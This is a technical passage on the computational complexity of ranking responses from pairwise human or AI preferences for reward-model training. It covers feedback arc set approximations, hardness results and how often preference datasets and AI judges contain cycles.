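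If the majorities contain a cycle, the program has no solution until we remove a feedback arc set from them. Minimising that set is the original NP-hard problem. Nasipuri and colleagues suggest a fast approximation that sorts responses by their weighted defeats, which gives the Borda order again and has an approximation ratio of 5. They never remove a unanimous preference and never need to, because unanimous preferences among annotators with consistent rankings can't form a cycle.

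The program can compute the individual corrections only for responses in the data, so they can't be used for new responses. A second program therefore penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer deploys only that part. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, its rewards violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit, which is a moderate gain.

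### Deep networks lose the guarantee of a best fit

Developers usually adjust all the weights of a deep network, training the features together with the final layer. The Bradley–Terry loss is then still convex in the rewards but no longer convex in the weights.

The smallest possible example has one feature x and two weights, with r = u · v · x. The weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 give identical rewards and so the same loss. Halfway between them, at u = v = 0, every response has a reward of zero. If r = x fits the data better than r = 0, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so the loss isn't convex. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

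Training a deep reward model is fast because each step takes little compute and developers stop when the model predicts held-out judgements well enough, with no guarantee that it has reached the lowest possible loss. Dong and colleagues also examine whether training features and rewards together finds the best compromise between their two kinds of loss, and prove that a round of joint training need not reduce either kind.

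## How close to the best ranking can a fast algorithm get?

If annotators have compared every pair of responses, a fast algorithm can in theory get as close to the best ranking as we like. If most pairs are missing, no fast algorithm can guarantee a ranking within any constant factor of the fewest possible contradictions, unless P = NP. The second result depended on an unproved conjecture until an AI model proved it in October 2026.

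### Sorting around a random pivot

The simplest algorithm with a good guarantee is KwikSort, which Ailon, Charikar and Newman (2008), in *Aggregating Inconsistent Information*, apply to tournaments and several related problems. It works like the standard sorting method Quicksort:

1. Pick one response at random as the pivot.
2. Put every response that beats the pivot before it, and every response that loses to it after it.
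3. Do the same within each of the two groups, and continue until no group has more than one response.

If the majorities contain no cycle, KwikSort returns the majority ranking. If they do, the result depends on the pivots. In the four-response example, the first pivot has these effects:

| First pivot | Placed before it | Placed after it | Final ranking | Margin contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
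| A | C | B, D | C, A, B, D | 6 |
| B | A | C, D | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| C | B | A, D | B, C, A, D | 2 |
| D | A, B, C | none | depends on the next pivot | 6, 4 or 2 |

Choosing D as the pivot leaves the whole cycle in one group, and the next pivot splits it in one of the same three ways. Each ranking therefore has probability one third. The contradicted margin averages 4, so the average total disagreement is 41 + 4 = 45, compared with 43 for the Kemeny ranking.

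### Why the expected ratio is 3

Suppose first that every contradicted majority counts as one error. Ailon et al. proved that KwikSort contradicts, on average, at most three times as many majorities as the best ranking does. They did this by attributing each error to a cycle of three responses.

Suppose KwikSort ranks b above a despite the arrow a → b. Neither can have been the pivot that separated them, because KwikSort puts every other response in the group on the correct side of the pivot. The pivot must have been some third response c, with b placed above it and a below it. So b beats c and c beats a, which completes the cycle a → b → c → a.

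For each three-cycle t, let p_t be the probability that one of its members becomes a pivot while all three are still in the same group. When this happens, KwikSort contradicts the arrow between the other two members. Each member is equally likely to be the pivot, so each arrow of t is contradicted in this way with probability p_t/3. The expected number of contradicted arrows is therefore the sum of p_t over all three-cycles.

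KwikSort can contradict an arrow only once, since its two ends then land in different groups. For any one arrow, the values p_t/3 of the three-cycles through it therefore add up to at most 1. Now let F be the set of arrows that the best ranking contradicts. It contains at least one arrow from every three-cycle, so

$$|F|\;\ge\;\sum_{e\in F}\;\sum_{t\,\ni\, e}\frac{p_t}{3}\;\ge\;\sum_t\frac{p_t}{3}\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{KwikSort's errors}]}{3}.$$

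KwikSort's average error can come close to the bound of 3 times the optimum. Suppose 20 responses are numbered so that each beats all the later ones, except that response 20 beats response 1. The best ranking contradicts one arrow. If the first pivot is any of the 18 responses in the middle, KwikSort puts 1 before the pivot and 20 after it, and makes only that one error. If the first pivot is 1, response 20 goes to the top and contradicts 18 arrows. If it is 20, response 1 goes to the bottom and also contradicts 18. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.7 errors, and it approaches 3 as the number of responses grows.

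A developer would run KwikSort several times and keep the best result. In this example, the chance that ten runs all go wrong is one in ten billion.

KwikSort also needs few comparisons, because it uses only pairs that include a pivot. For 100 responses, it compares fewer than 650 of the 4,950 pairs on average, whatever cycles the preferences contain. A developer who can choose which pairs to send to annotators could therefore avoid most of the labelling. However, checking which of several runs is best requires the other pairs too.

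### When annotators are divided

A majority of 11 to 9 should count for less than one of 20 to 0, so a ranking can be scored by the total number of judgements it contradicts. KwikSort can still sort by majorities under this measure, but its guaranteed ratio to the minimum rises from 3 to 5. The ratio applies to the whole count, including contradictions that no ranking can avoid because people disagree about a pair. In the four-response example, the worst ranking KwikSort can return contradicts 47 judgements, only 9% more than the minimum, although the margin it contradicts is three times that of the best ranking.

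Linear programming improves the guarantee. Let x_ab be 1 if a ranking puts a above b and 0 if it puts b above a. These numbers describe a ranking exactly when x_ab + x_ba = 1 for every pair and

$$x_{ab}+x_{bc}+x_{ca}\le 2$$

for every three responses, which rules out cycles. The cost is a weighted sum of the x's. Finding the best whole numbers is the original NP-hard problem, but if we also allow fractions, a linear program finds the best values in polynomial time. Every ranking is still a permitted solution, so the program's optimum can't exceed the cost of the best ranking. It gives an auditor a lower bound to hold a proposed ranking against.

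To turn the fractions into a ranking, the algorithm again picks random pivots, but it puts a response a before the pivot c with probability x_ac instead of following the majority. This lowers the ratio to 2.5, both for counted majorities and for divided annotators. In the four-response example, the program sets x_AB to 0 and x_BC and x_CA to 1, since that gives up the smallest margin. All its values are 0 or 1, so no placement is left to chance and every run returns the Kemeny ranking B, C, A, D.

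If each annotator has ranked all the responses, an even simpler method is to pick one annotator at random and use that person's ranking. Its expected total Kendall tau distance to the annotators' rankings is at most twice the minimum. This is because the distance between two annotators' rankings is at most the sum of their distances to the Kemeny ranking, and averaging over all pairs of annotators gives the factor of 2. In the four-response example, the expected total is 48.1, about 12% above the minimum of 43. Choosing the annotator's ranking with the smallest total achieves the minimum here, because five annotators happened to submit the Kemeny ranking.

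The two approaches tend to fail on different data. KwikSort does well when nearly everyone agrees on each pair but each person has a few odd opinions, while a random annotator's ranking does badly. Ailon and colleagues run both and keep the better result, which has an expected ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57. Replacing plain KwikSort with the linear program lowers the ratio to 4/3.

### Ordering by wins

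Sorting the responses by Borda score takes even less computation, and Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that it has a ratio of 5. Bradley–Terry training with free scores and complete comparisons also orders responses by Borda score, so the resulting ranking contradicts at most five times as many judgements as necessary, even though training doesn't directly minimise that number.

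The proof compares two numbers for each response a. One is its position s(a), the number of responses ranked above it. The other is its total share of losses,

$$\ell(a)=\sum_{b\ne a}P(b\succ a).$$

If annotators were unanimous and had no cycles, every response above a would add 1 to ℓ(a) and every response below it would add 0, so s(a) and ℓ(a) would be equal. Each preference that a ranking contradicts can widen the gap between them only for the two responses involved, and by at most the share of annotators who hold that preference. The gaps |s(a) − ℓ(a)| therefore add up to at most 2C, where C is the ranking's cost divided by the number of annotators.

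Let C* be the cost of the best ranking on this scale. The best ranking's gaps add up to at most 2C*. The Borda order sorts responses by ℓ, which minimizes the sum of the gaps, so its gaps also add up to at most 2C*. The positions in the two rankings therefore differ by at most 4C* in total. The number of pairs that two rankings order differently is at most their total difference in position, and each such pair adds at most 1 to the cost. The Borda order's cost is thus at most C* + 4C* = 5C*.

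The same argument applies to Copeland scores when each majority counts as 1. A reward model trained on majority labels ranks by Copeland score, so its ranking contradicts at most five times as many majorities as a Slater ranking does.

Coppersmith and colleagues also show that the factor of 5 for ordering by wins can't be improved, however ties are broken. They arrange the responses in a long row of blocks, each containing 2x + 1 responses in a clear order. They then add upsets, in which late members of one block beat early members of the blocks before it. The upsets give the weaker members of each block extra wins and the stronger members extra losses, just enough to reverse their order by score. Ordering by wins keeps the blocks in the right sequence but reverses the order within almost every block. This contradicts about 2x² arrows per block in addition to the x²/2 upsets that the original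 order contradicts, for a total of about 2.5x², or five times as many as the original order.

### When a ratio is informative

A ranking in random order contradicts half of all judgements on average, so an approximation ratio is useful only if it guarantees fewer contradictions than that. A ratio of 5 does so only when the best ranking contradicts fewer than 10% of the judgements. The limit is about 17% for a ratio of 3, 25% for a ratio of 2, and 37.5% for a ratio of 4/3.

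In the four-response example, even the Kemeny ranking contradicts 43 of 120 judgements, or 36%. A ratio of 4/3 promises a cost of at most 57, barely better than the 60 of a random order, and the weaker ratios promise nothing. The rankings that the algorithms actually return are much better than this:

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Random order | 60 on average |
| Random annotator's ranking | 48.1 on average |
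| KwikSort, one run | 45 on average |
| Borda order (A, B, C, D) | 45 |
| Linear program with random pivots | 43 |
| Kemeny ranking (B, C, A, D) | 43 |

Worst-case ratios are most informative when people nearly agree, such as in judging whether a program runs, and least informative on matters of taste.

### Getting arbitrarily close

A polynomial-time approximation scheme takes any tolerance ε > 0 and returns a ranking whose total disagreement with the preferences is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. For a fixed ε it runs in polynomial time, but the running time may rise steeply as ε shrinks. *How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) gives such a scheme for tournaments and Kemeny rankings.

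They treat two situations differently. If even the best ranking contradicts a sizeable share of all arrows, a small absolute error is also a small relative one. For example, if the best ranking contradicts n²/100 arrows, contradicting another n²/1,000 makes the result only 10% worse. By working from a random sample of the responses, earlier algorithms could already find a ranking that contradicts at most βn² more arrows than the best one, for any fixed β.

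That error is too large if the best ranking contradicts few arrows. In that case, though, a fast algorithm such as ordering by wins also produces a ranking that contradicts few arrows, and by the argument about positions, this ranking must put most responses close to their positions in the best ranking. The scheme first improves this ranking by moving one response at a time until no single move helps. It then cuts the ranking at a random point in its middle third and treats the two parts separately.

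A response x could end up in the wrong half, far from its place in the best ranking and on the wrong side of nearly n other responses. The single moves keep this from adding many disagreements with the human preferences. Moving x to its place in the best ranking can't improve the current ranking, and moving x to its current place can't improve the best ranking. If the other responses are in roughly the same order in both rankings, x must win about half of its comparisons with the responses between its two places, so both places give about the same number of disagreements.

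The running time includes a term of n⁶/ε, which is 10^13 steps for 100 responses and a tolerance of 10%, and another that is doubly exponential in 1/ε. At that tolerance, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's formula gives a β below 10^−111. This makes βn² far less than one arrow for any number of responses a developer could collect, so the sampling step would have to find an exact optimum. The scheme proves that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve any fixed ratio above 1 on tournaments, but it is impractical with these settings.

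Improving the ranking by moving one response at a time is the useful part, and Patrick Slater and G. G. Alway already did this in 1961. In the four-response example, moving A to third place in the Borda order A, B, C, D contradicts A → B but satisfies C → A. This lowers the total disagreement from 45 to 43 and gives the Kemeny ranking. In the 20-response example, one move reduces the errors from 18 to 1 in either of KwikSort's bad outcomes.

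Moving one response at a time can also get stuck at a ranking that isn't the best. Suppose four responses form a ring, where W → X has margin 2, X → Y has margin 10, Y → Z has margin 4 and Z → W has margin 10, with ties elsewhere. The order Z, W, X, Y contradicts only Y → Z, for a contradicted margin of 4. No single move reduces this margin, but moving X and Y together to the front reduces it to 2.

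In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (2012), Alnur Ali and Marina Meilă compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. The best choice depended on how much the rankings agreed. When agreement was weak but not absent, local search of this kind was among the strongest methods, along with exact integer programming and a shortened version of an exact search.

### When most pairs are missing

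All the guarantees so far assume that annotators have compared every pair. KwikSort cannot place a response that nobody has compared with the pivot. The proof of its guarantee also relies on short cycles, and a graph with missing pairs can have long cycles without any short ones. Karp's graph for the triangle, for instance, has cycles of four arrows but none of three.

Ordering by wins can fail badly too. Suppose 100 responses form a ring in which annotators have compared each response only with its two neighbours, and each beats the next. The best ranking contradicts one judgement. But every response has one win and one loss, so counting wins can't separate them, and breaking the ties at random contradicts about 50 judgements. Bradley–Terry training gives all 100 responses the same reward, because the reward differences around the ring must add up to zero and the loss is lowest when they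 are all equal.

Filling in each missing pair as a tie weakens an approximation guarantee, because it adds the same number of contradictions to every ranking. With 1,000 responses and 5,000 judged pairs, one judgement each, 494,500 pairs are missing. At half a contradiction each, they add 247,250 contradictions to every ranking's total. An algorithm that comes within 1% of the minimum total could still contradict about 2,470 more of the 5,000 real judgements than the best ranking does, which is almost half of them. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme therefore requires the weights of the two directions to add up to at least some fixed positive amount for every pair.

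The best general algorithm has a ratio of order log n · log log n. Paul Seymour and later Guy Even, Joseph Naor, Baruch Schieber and Madhu Sudan developed it in the 1990s. It also starts from a linear program, which gives each arrow a length between 0 and 1 so that the lengths around every cycle add up to at least 1, and minimises the sum of length times weight. Giving the arrows in a feedback arc set length 1 and all others length 0 satisfies these constraints, so the program's optimum is at most the weight of the minimum feedback arc set.

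The algorithm then divides the graph by starting from one response and gathering all responses within a certain distance along the arrows. It increases the distance until the arrows leaving the group weigh little compared with what the group contains. It removes those arrows, ranks the group below everything else, and repeats the procedure inside both parts. Because every cycle has length at least 1, the algorithm can always find a low-weight set of arrows to remove before a group contains a whole cycle. Each round of cutting adds to the total weight removed, and the logarithms come from the number of scales at which the algorithm has to cut. For 1,000 responses, log n · log log n is about 13, before a constant factor that the notation leaves out.

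### Keeping arrows and removing arrows

The ranking that agrees with the most judgements also contradicts the fewest, but approximating the maximum number of agreements is a different problem from approximating the minimum number of contradictions. To agree with at least half of all judgements, we can take any ranking and its reverse and keep whichever agrees with more judgements, because every judgement agrees with one of them.

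Suppose the best ranking agrees with 990 of 1,000 judgements and contradicts the other 10. A ranking that agrees with only 500 still achieves more than half the best possible agreement, but it contradicts 500 judgements, which is 50 times the minimum. A guarantee of at most twice the minimum number of contradictions would be far stronger, since it would allow at most 20.

A fast algorithm can do slightly better than half when each response appears in few comparisons. Coppersmith and colleagues cite algorithms whose advantage over half is proportional to 1/√Δ, where Δ is the largest number of comparisons for any response. That advantage disappears if Δ has no limit.

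In 2008 Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Prasad Raghavendra proved that, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find a ranking that agrees with 51% of the judgements, even when some ranking agrees with 99%. The same holds for 50.1% and 99.9%, and for percentages even closer to 50% and 100%. The theorem also limits how well a fast algorithm can minimize contradictions. In the first case, the best ranking contradicts 1% of judgements while a fast algorithm may contradict 49%, a ratio of 49. In the second, the ratio is 499. Because the ratio can be made as large as we like, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for contradictions under the same assumptions.

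The previous section's hardness result for linear rewards has the same form, but there the difficulty came from features that all responses share. Here the missing comparisons are enough to make the problem hard, even though the developer can set every reward freely.

### The Unique Games Conjecture, proved in 2026

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns a puzzle in which we colour the dots of a network, and a rule on each connection sets the colour one end must have, given the colour of the other. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that the rules may conflict, so the aim is to satisfy as many as possible.

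If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy. We choose a colour for one dot, follow the rules from dot to dot, and try another colour if we meet a conflict. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, finding a colouring that satisfies 1% of the rules is NP-hard even when some colouring satisfies 99% of them. Similarly, we can quickly test whether a perfect ranking exists, but when a few contradictions are unavoidable, even a mediocre ranking can be hard to find.

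For more than two decades, many of the best hardness results for approximation depended on this conjecture. Without it, the bounds for removing cycles were much weaker. When *Inapproximability of Feedback Vertex Set for Bounded Length Cycles* appeared, approximation was known to be NP-hard only within a factor of about 1.36. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra raised that factor to about 1.41 by proving a weaker form of the conjecture. Both figures were proved for vertex cover. They also apply to feedback arc sets, because Karp's reduction turns a good approximation for feedback arc sets into an equally good one for vertex cover.

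Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by one of its models, with a certificate in Lean. The proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT to the colouring puzzle. The 2008 theorem therefore no longer needs to assume the conjecture. When most pairs are missing, it is NP-hard to find a ranking within any constant factor of the fewest contradictions, and also NP-hard to do noticeably better than half on agreement.

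The same release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), contains a second way to prove the bound on contradictions. It uses direct reductions that don't rely on the conjecture, including one for the directed feedback vertex set problem, which asks for the fewest dots whose removal leaves no cycle. Approximating that problem within any constant factor is NP-hard. Guruswami and Lee (2016) had already proved this assuming the conjecture, in *Simple Proof of Hardness of Feedback Vertex Set*.

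The result for removing dots (feedback vertex sets) also applies to removing arrows (feedback arc sets). Karp's reduction splits each dot in two and joins the halves with an arrow, so removing that arrow has the same effect as removing the dot. A constant ratio for arrows would therefore give one for dots.

Neither route affects complete data, where Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme still applies. For incomplete data, an algorithm whose ratio grows more slowly than log n · log log n could still exist. The bounds also concern the worst case over graphs of every size, so they have little bearing on a prompt with a handful of responses.

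### A good ratio doesn't protect the top response

A developer often cares most about which response ranks first, because training pushes the language model towards it. But the ranking objective sums over all pairs of responses, and the top response appears in very few of them.

Suppose 1,000 responses form a tournament and the best ranking contradicts 10% of the 499,500 arrows, or 49,950. Moving the last-place response to the top affects only its 999 arrows, so the number of contradicted arrows rises by at most 2%. An algorithm with an approximation ratio of 1.02, much better than any practical guarantee, could therefore put the worst response first. With 100 responses and the same 10% contradiction rate, the move adds up to 20%. In the four-response example, the Borda order A, B, C, D has less than 5% more disagreement than the Kemeny ranking but puts A first instead of B.

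Some algorithms always rank a Condorcet winner (a response preferred to every other) first, which their approximation ratios alone don't guarantee. KwikSort does so because it places the winner before every pivot it is compared with. Improving a ranking by moving one response at a time does so too, because moving the winner to the top removes its contradictions with the responses above it and creates none. Ordering by Borda score, and hence ordinary Bradley–Terry training, has a better-than-random guarantee when annotators nearly agree, but it can rank a Condorcet winner second or lower.

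## Are the preference datasets people collect hard cases?

Most preference datasets are not hard cases. They usually contain two to nine responses per prompt, and a computer can find the exact best ranking of nine responses in well under a second. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the number of responses, so it could matter for larger sets, such as the 64 or more responses that a developer might sample from a model for one prompt. The few measurements of such sets suggest that they are much more orderly than the worst case.

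### Exact rankings of small sets

Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by finding the best order of every subset, starting with the smallest. Let C(S) be the smallest number of judgements that any order of the responses in S contradicts. Some response v must come last in S, which contradicts every judgement that prefers v to another member of S. Therefore

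$$C(S)=\min_{v\in S}\Big[\,C(S\setminus\{v\})+\sum_{u\in S\setminus\{v\}} n(v,u)\Big].$$

Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, use this recurrence as part of a faster algorithm.

In the four-response example, if S contains A, B and C, ranking A last contradicts 26 votes: 7 from the best order of B and C, 11 for A over B, and 8 for A over C. The total is 30 if B comes last and 28 if C does, so A should be last. Ranking D below all three contradicts another 17 votes, which gives the Kemeny ranking's total of 43.

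A set of n responses has 2ⁿ subsets. For n = 9 there are 512 subsets and 2,304 ways to choose a subset and its last member. Checking all of these for 100,000 prompts of that size would take about 230 million steps. Thirty responses have about a billion subsets, which a server can still handle. But 64 responses have about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take about 585 years to process at a billion subsets per second.

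Integer programming can often solve larger cases. It starts with the linear program from the previous section, which allows a response to be partly above and partly below another. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is an optimal ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a pair with a fractional value, solves one version with the first response above the second and another with the second above the first, and repeats. It can discard any version whose lower bound rules out improving on a ranking it has already found.

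The number of versions of the program can grow exponentially, but often only a few are needed. For 64 responses, the program covers 2,016 pairs and has 83,328 constraints against three-cycles, a moderate size for modern software. Ordering the industries in an economic table is also a weighted feedback arc set problem, and in the 1980s Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt used a related method to solve it exactly for tables with up to 60 industries.

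### When few comparisons conflict

If the best ranking of a tournament contradicts only k arrows, the number of contests a response loses is a good guide to its position in that ranking. As in the proof for ordering by wins, the differences between each response's losses and its position add up to at most 2k, so only about √k responses can have a position that differs from their number of losses by more than about √k.

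*Faster FAST (Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (Feige, 2009) finds a small set of suspects that is certain to include these misplaced responses. A suspect is a response with many arrows that each lie on many three-cycles. For each position in the ranking, dynamic programming then considers only the suspects and the responses with about the right number of losses for that position. The running time is 2^O(√k) times a polynomial in n, so it is polynomial if k grows no faster than (log n)².

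The constants matter for realistic sizes. Feige's proof allows up to 52√k candidates for each position, which is about 74 when k is 2. For a pool of 64 responses, this guarantee is no better than that of simply considering every subset. Feige did not try to optimise the constants, so an implementation might do much better.

Karpinski and Schudy prove a similar bound for annotators who disagree. In their version, k is the average Kendall tau distance between the Kemeny ranking and the annotators' rankings. When annotators disagree about a pair, any ranking contradicts some of them, and k counts those contradictions. If annotators split 60–40 on every pair of 64 responses, k is at least 806, even if the majority preferences form no cycle and simple sorting finds the best ranking. A large k in this sense therefore doesn't show that a dataset is hard.

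They also show that a much better dependence on k is unlikely. Karp's reduction turns a network of n vertices into 2n responses, and treating the missing comparisons as ties gives a problem in which k is at most proportional to n². An algorithm that runs in 2^o(√k) time would therefore solve vertex cover in 2^o(n) time. This would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, under which 3-SAT can't be solved in time subexponential in the number of variables.

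Another approach is to shrink the problem before solving it. Bessy, Fomin and colleagues (2009), in *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments*, use several rules for this:

- If a response is on no three-cycle, delete it. The best ranking can put everything that beats it above it and everything it beats below it. In the four-response example, this rule removes D.
- If an arrow is on more than k three-cycles, reverse it and reduce k by one. A ranking that respected this arrow would have to contradict a different arrow in each of those cycles, which would be more than k.

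Further rules reduce any tournament with k unavoidable conflicts to at most (2 + ε)k responses, for any fixed ε > 0. A pool of 64 responses with five such conflicts would shrink to about ten. The last stage relies on Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's approximation scheme, which is impractical, but the simpler rules alone guarantee that at most 33 of the 64 responses remain.

### Patterns that are easy at any size

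If each annotator ranks the items consistently and more than two thirds of annotators agree with the majority on every pair, the majority preferences can't form a cycle. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a three-item cycle, so the shares of annotators supporting them add up to at most 200%, and all three can't exceed two thirds. Sorting the items by majority preference then gives the unique Kemeny ranking.

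Madarasi proves that this threshold is sharp. For any fixed number of annotators, three or more, the problem is NP-hard if majorities of two thirds or less are allowed. To guarantee an easy case, three annotators must therefore be unanimous on every pair, five must split at least 4–1, and twenty must split at least 14–6. In the four-response example, only the 20–0 vote for A over D is large enough. Real datasets nearly always include some closer votes, which remove the guarantee but don't necessarily create a cycle.

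Another easy class depends on how the cycles overlap. An auditor can prove that some conflicts are unavoidable by finding a cycle packing, a collection of cycles in which no arrow appears more often than its margin. Any ranking must give up at least one unit of margin for each cycle in the packing. In the four-response example, the packing can use the cycle A → B → C → A twice because A → B has margin 2. Any ranking must therefore give up at least 2 units, which is the amount the Kemeny ranking gives up.

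A tournament is cycle Mengerian if the largest packing equals the smallest margin a ranking must give up, whatever the margins are. Every tournament with five responses has this property, and larger ones have it exactly when they contain none of four small forbidden patterns. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best ranking of such a tournament in time proportional to n⁹ for n responses. That is polynomial, but 64 responses would take about 1.8 × 10^16 steps, or roughly seven months at a billion steps per second. The linear program from the previous section is more useful in practice, because its optimum equals the margin the best ranking gives up for all these tournaments. However, a large random tournament will almost certainly contain one of the forbidden patterns, so a big pool with many errors is unlikely to have the property.

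Preferences that are intransitive because of random errors can be easy to rank for a different reason. Braverman and Mossel assumed, as Condorcet did, that there is a correct order and that each judgement is independently right with probability p > ½. They proved that an algorithm can then, with high probability, find the most likely order exactly in polynomial time. Each of the n responses in that order is very likely to be within about log n places of its true position, so a dynamic program can start from a roughly correct order and consider only small movements. A window of c log₂ n responses has n^c subsets, which is polynomial in n.

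The exponent in their bound grows as 1/(p − ½)⁴, so the guarantee is weak when judgements are only slightly better than chance. Still, the result shows that random errors alone don't produce the carefully arranged conflicts used in the hardness proofs. If random errors reverse k arrows, the best ranking differs from the true order on at most 2k pairs, because the true order contradicts k arrows and the best ranking contradicts at most k.

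### What the datasets contain

Preference datasets vary in how many responses they contain per prompt and in how people or models judge them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) estimates preferences using HelpSteer2, which has 11,826 dialogues with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples many more responses per prompt, 64 or 128, and uses a preference model to compare every pair. The table compares these with other well-known examples.

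| Data | Responses per prompt | Judgements | Subsets for exact ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 2 | one person chooses | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | several people rate each response | 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | GPT-4 rates each response | 16 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | one chosen and three rejected responses | 16 |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT data | 4 to 9 | one person ranks all the responses | 16 to 512 |
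| Hosseini and colleagues' smaller pools | 64 | a model compares every pair | 1.8 × 10^19 |

A single pair can't form a cycle, however many people judge it. Judgements from different prompts can still conflict if the reward model scores responses using shared features, but that is the problem of fitting a linear reward and can occur without cycles.

Some formats also prevent cycles when there are more than two responses. A person who ranks nine responses provides 36 comparisons, all of which agree with that ranking. InstructGPT collected rankings like this, so its format could record a majority cycle only if several people ranked the same responses. Ratings prevent cycles even when several people rate the same responses, because averaging their ratings still gives one number per response.

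The absence of cycles in these datasets is therefore weak evidence about how common cycles are in people's preferences. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a dataset never compares A with C, it doesn't show the cycle, and training ranks A first. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first instead. The developer couldn't tell from the recorded data that the result depended on which pair was left out.

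Collecting every comparison is much more expensive in large pools. A pool of 64 responses requires 2,016 judgements per prompt even if each pair is judged only once, and a pool of 128 requires 8,128, so developers who work with such pools usually rely on models as judges.

### How often random panels produce cycles

Liu and colleagues proved that a reward can match the majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also estimated how often cycles occur. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the share of people who hold each ranking determines the majorities. When they drew these shares at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

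For more responses, they use a standard model from voting theory called impartial culture, in which each annotator independently picks one of the n! rankings with equal probability. With at least three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

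Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or one in 18. If a larger set of responses is divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, so the probability that none of them contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. That probability is 84% for nine responses, 30% for 64 and 0.3% for 300. Cycles can also involve responses from different groups, so the chance of avoiding all cycles is even lower.

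Impartial culture is unrealistic because it treats all responses as equally good. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the same kind of bound for the Luce model, in which every response a has a positive weight λ_a. Each annotator picks a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. The weights must stay between two fixed limits as the number of responses grows, and the bound's constants now depend on these limits and on the number of annotators.

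They conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences with high probability. But their theorem concerns the majorities in a panel of fixed size. In the whole population described by the Luce model, the share of people who prefer a to b is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\lambda_b},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards r(a) = ln λ_a. A scalar reward therefore fits the population perfectly. The cycles arise because a few annotators judge an ever larger number of responses of similar quality, and some of their majorities go the wrong way by chance. A larger panel would make these cycles rarer for any fixed set of responses with different weights. The theorem explains why small panels produce cycles, but it doesn't show that the population has cyclic preferences.

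Liu and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and for large panels it falls almost as fast as 1/n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the 1/√n rate suggests about a one in eight chance for three annotators and 64 responses.

By contrast, in 73.8% of the 64-response samples that Hosseini and colleagues studied, the response with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner existed at least that often, because in some of the other samples a response with a lower Borda score may have beaten all the others. When there is a Condorcet winner, a developer can find and confirm it with at most 125 of the 2,016 possible comparisons, even if computing a full ranking would be hard.

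These preferences came from LLaMA3-PM, an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two responses directly, and not from people. All the responses came from one language model, and Hosseini and colleagues do not say which of their three datasets supplied the prompts. We therefore can't infer from the result how often a group of people would agree on a winner. There could also be cycles among the other 63 responses, which would still affect the full ranking.

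### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues measured how often AI judges produce cycles on sets of four responses from RewardBench 2 in *Voting with the Graph*. GPT-5.2 produced cycles in 5.0% of the sets and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets, because 40 of the 64 possible tournaments on four responses contain one.

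If a judge had a fixed ranking and made independent mistakes, an error rate of 2% to 3% per comparison would produce cycles in about 6% to 9% of sets. But judges disagree with the dataset's preferred answers much more often than that. With one of the prompts tested, Qwen3-32B chose the wrong response in about 14% of comparisons. Independent errors at that rate would produce cycles in about a third of sets, but only 6.7% of its sets contained one.

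One explanation is that many of the errors are systematic. A judge that always prefers the longer response can often be wrong without producing a cycle. Errors could also occur mainly between responses of nearly equal quality. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives another consistent ranking, so these errors are hard to detect by counting cycles. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

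Ties also affect the count, because a tie adds no arrow to the graph. With a different prompt, Qwen3-32B's cycle rate fell to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 85.7% to 76.8%. The researchers attribute this to the number of ties. Prompts that encourage a clear decision produce more correct comparisons, but also more opportunities for a cycle.

Cycle rates from sets of different sizes are not comparable either. In the researchers' simulations of 8 to 12 responses with a true order, independent errors in 10% of comparisons produced at least one cycle in 94.7% of trials, and errors in 30% did so in 99.9%. Almost every large set will therefore contain a cycle if its judge makes random mistakes. To tell whether a set is hard to rank, a developer would need to know how many comparisons conflict and how the cycles overlap.

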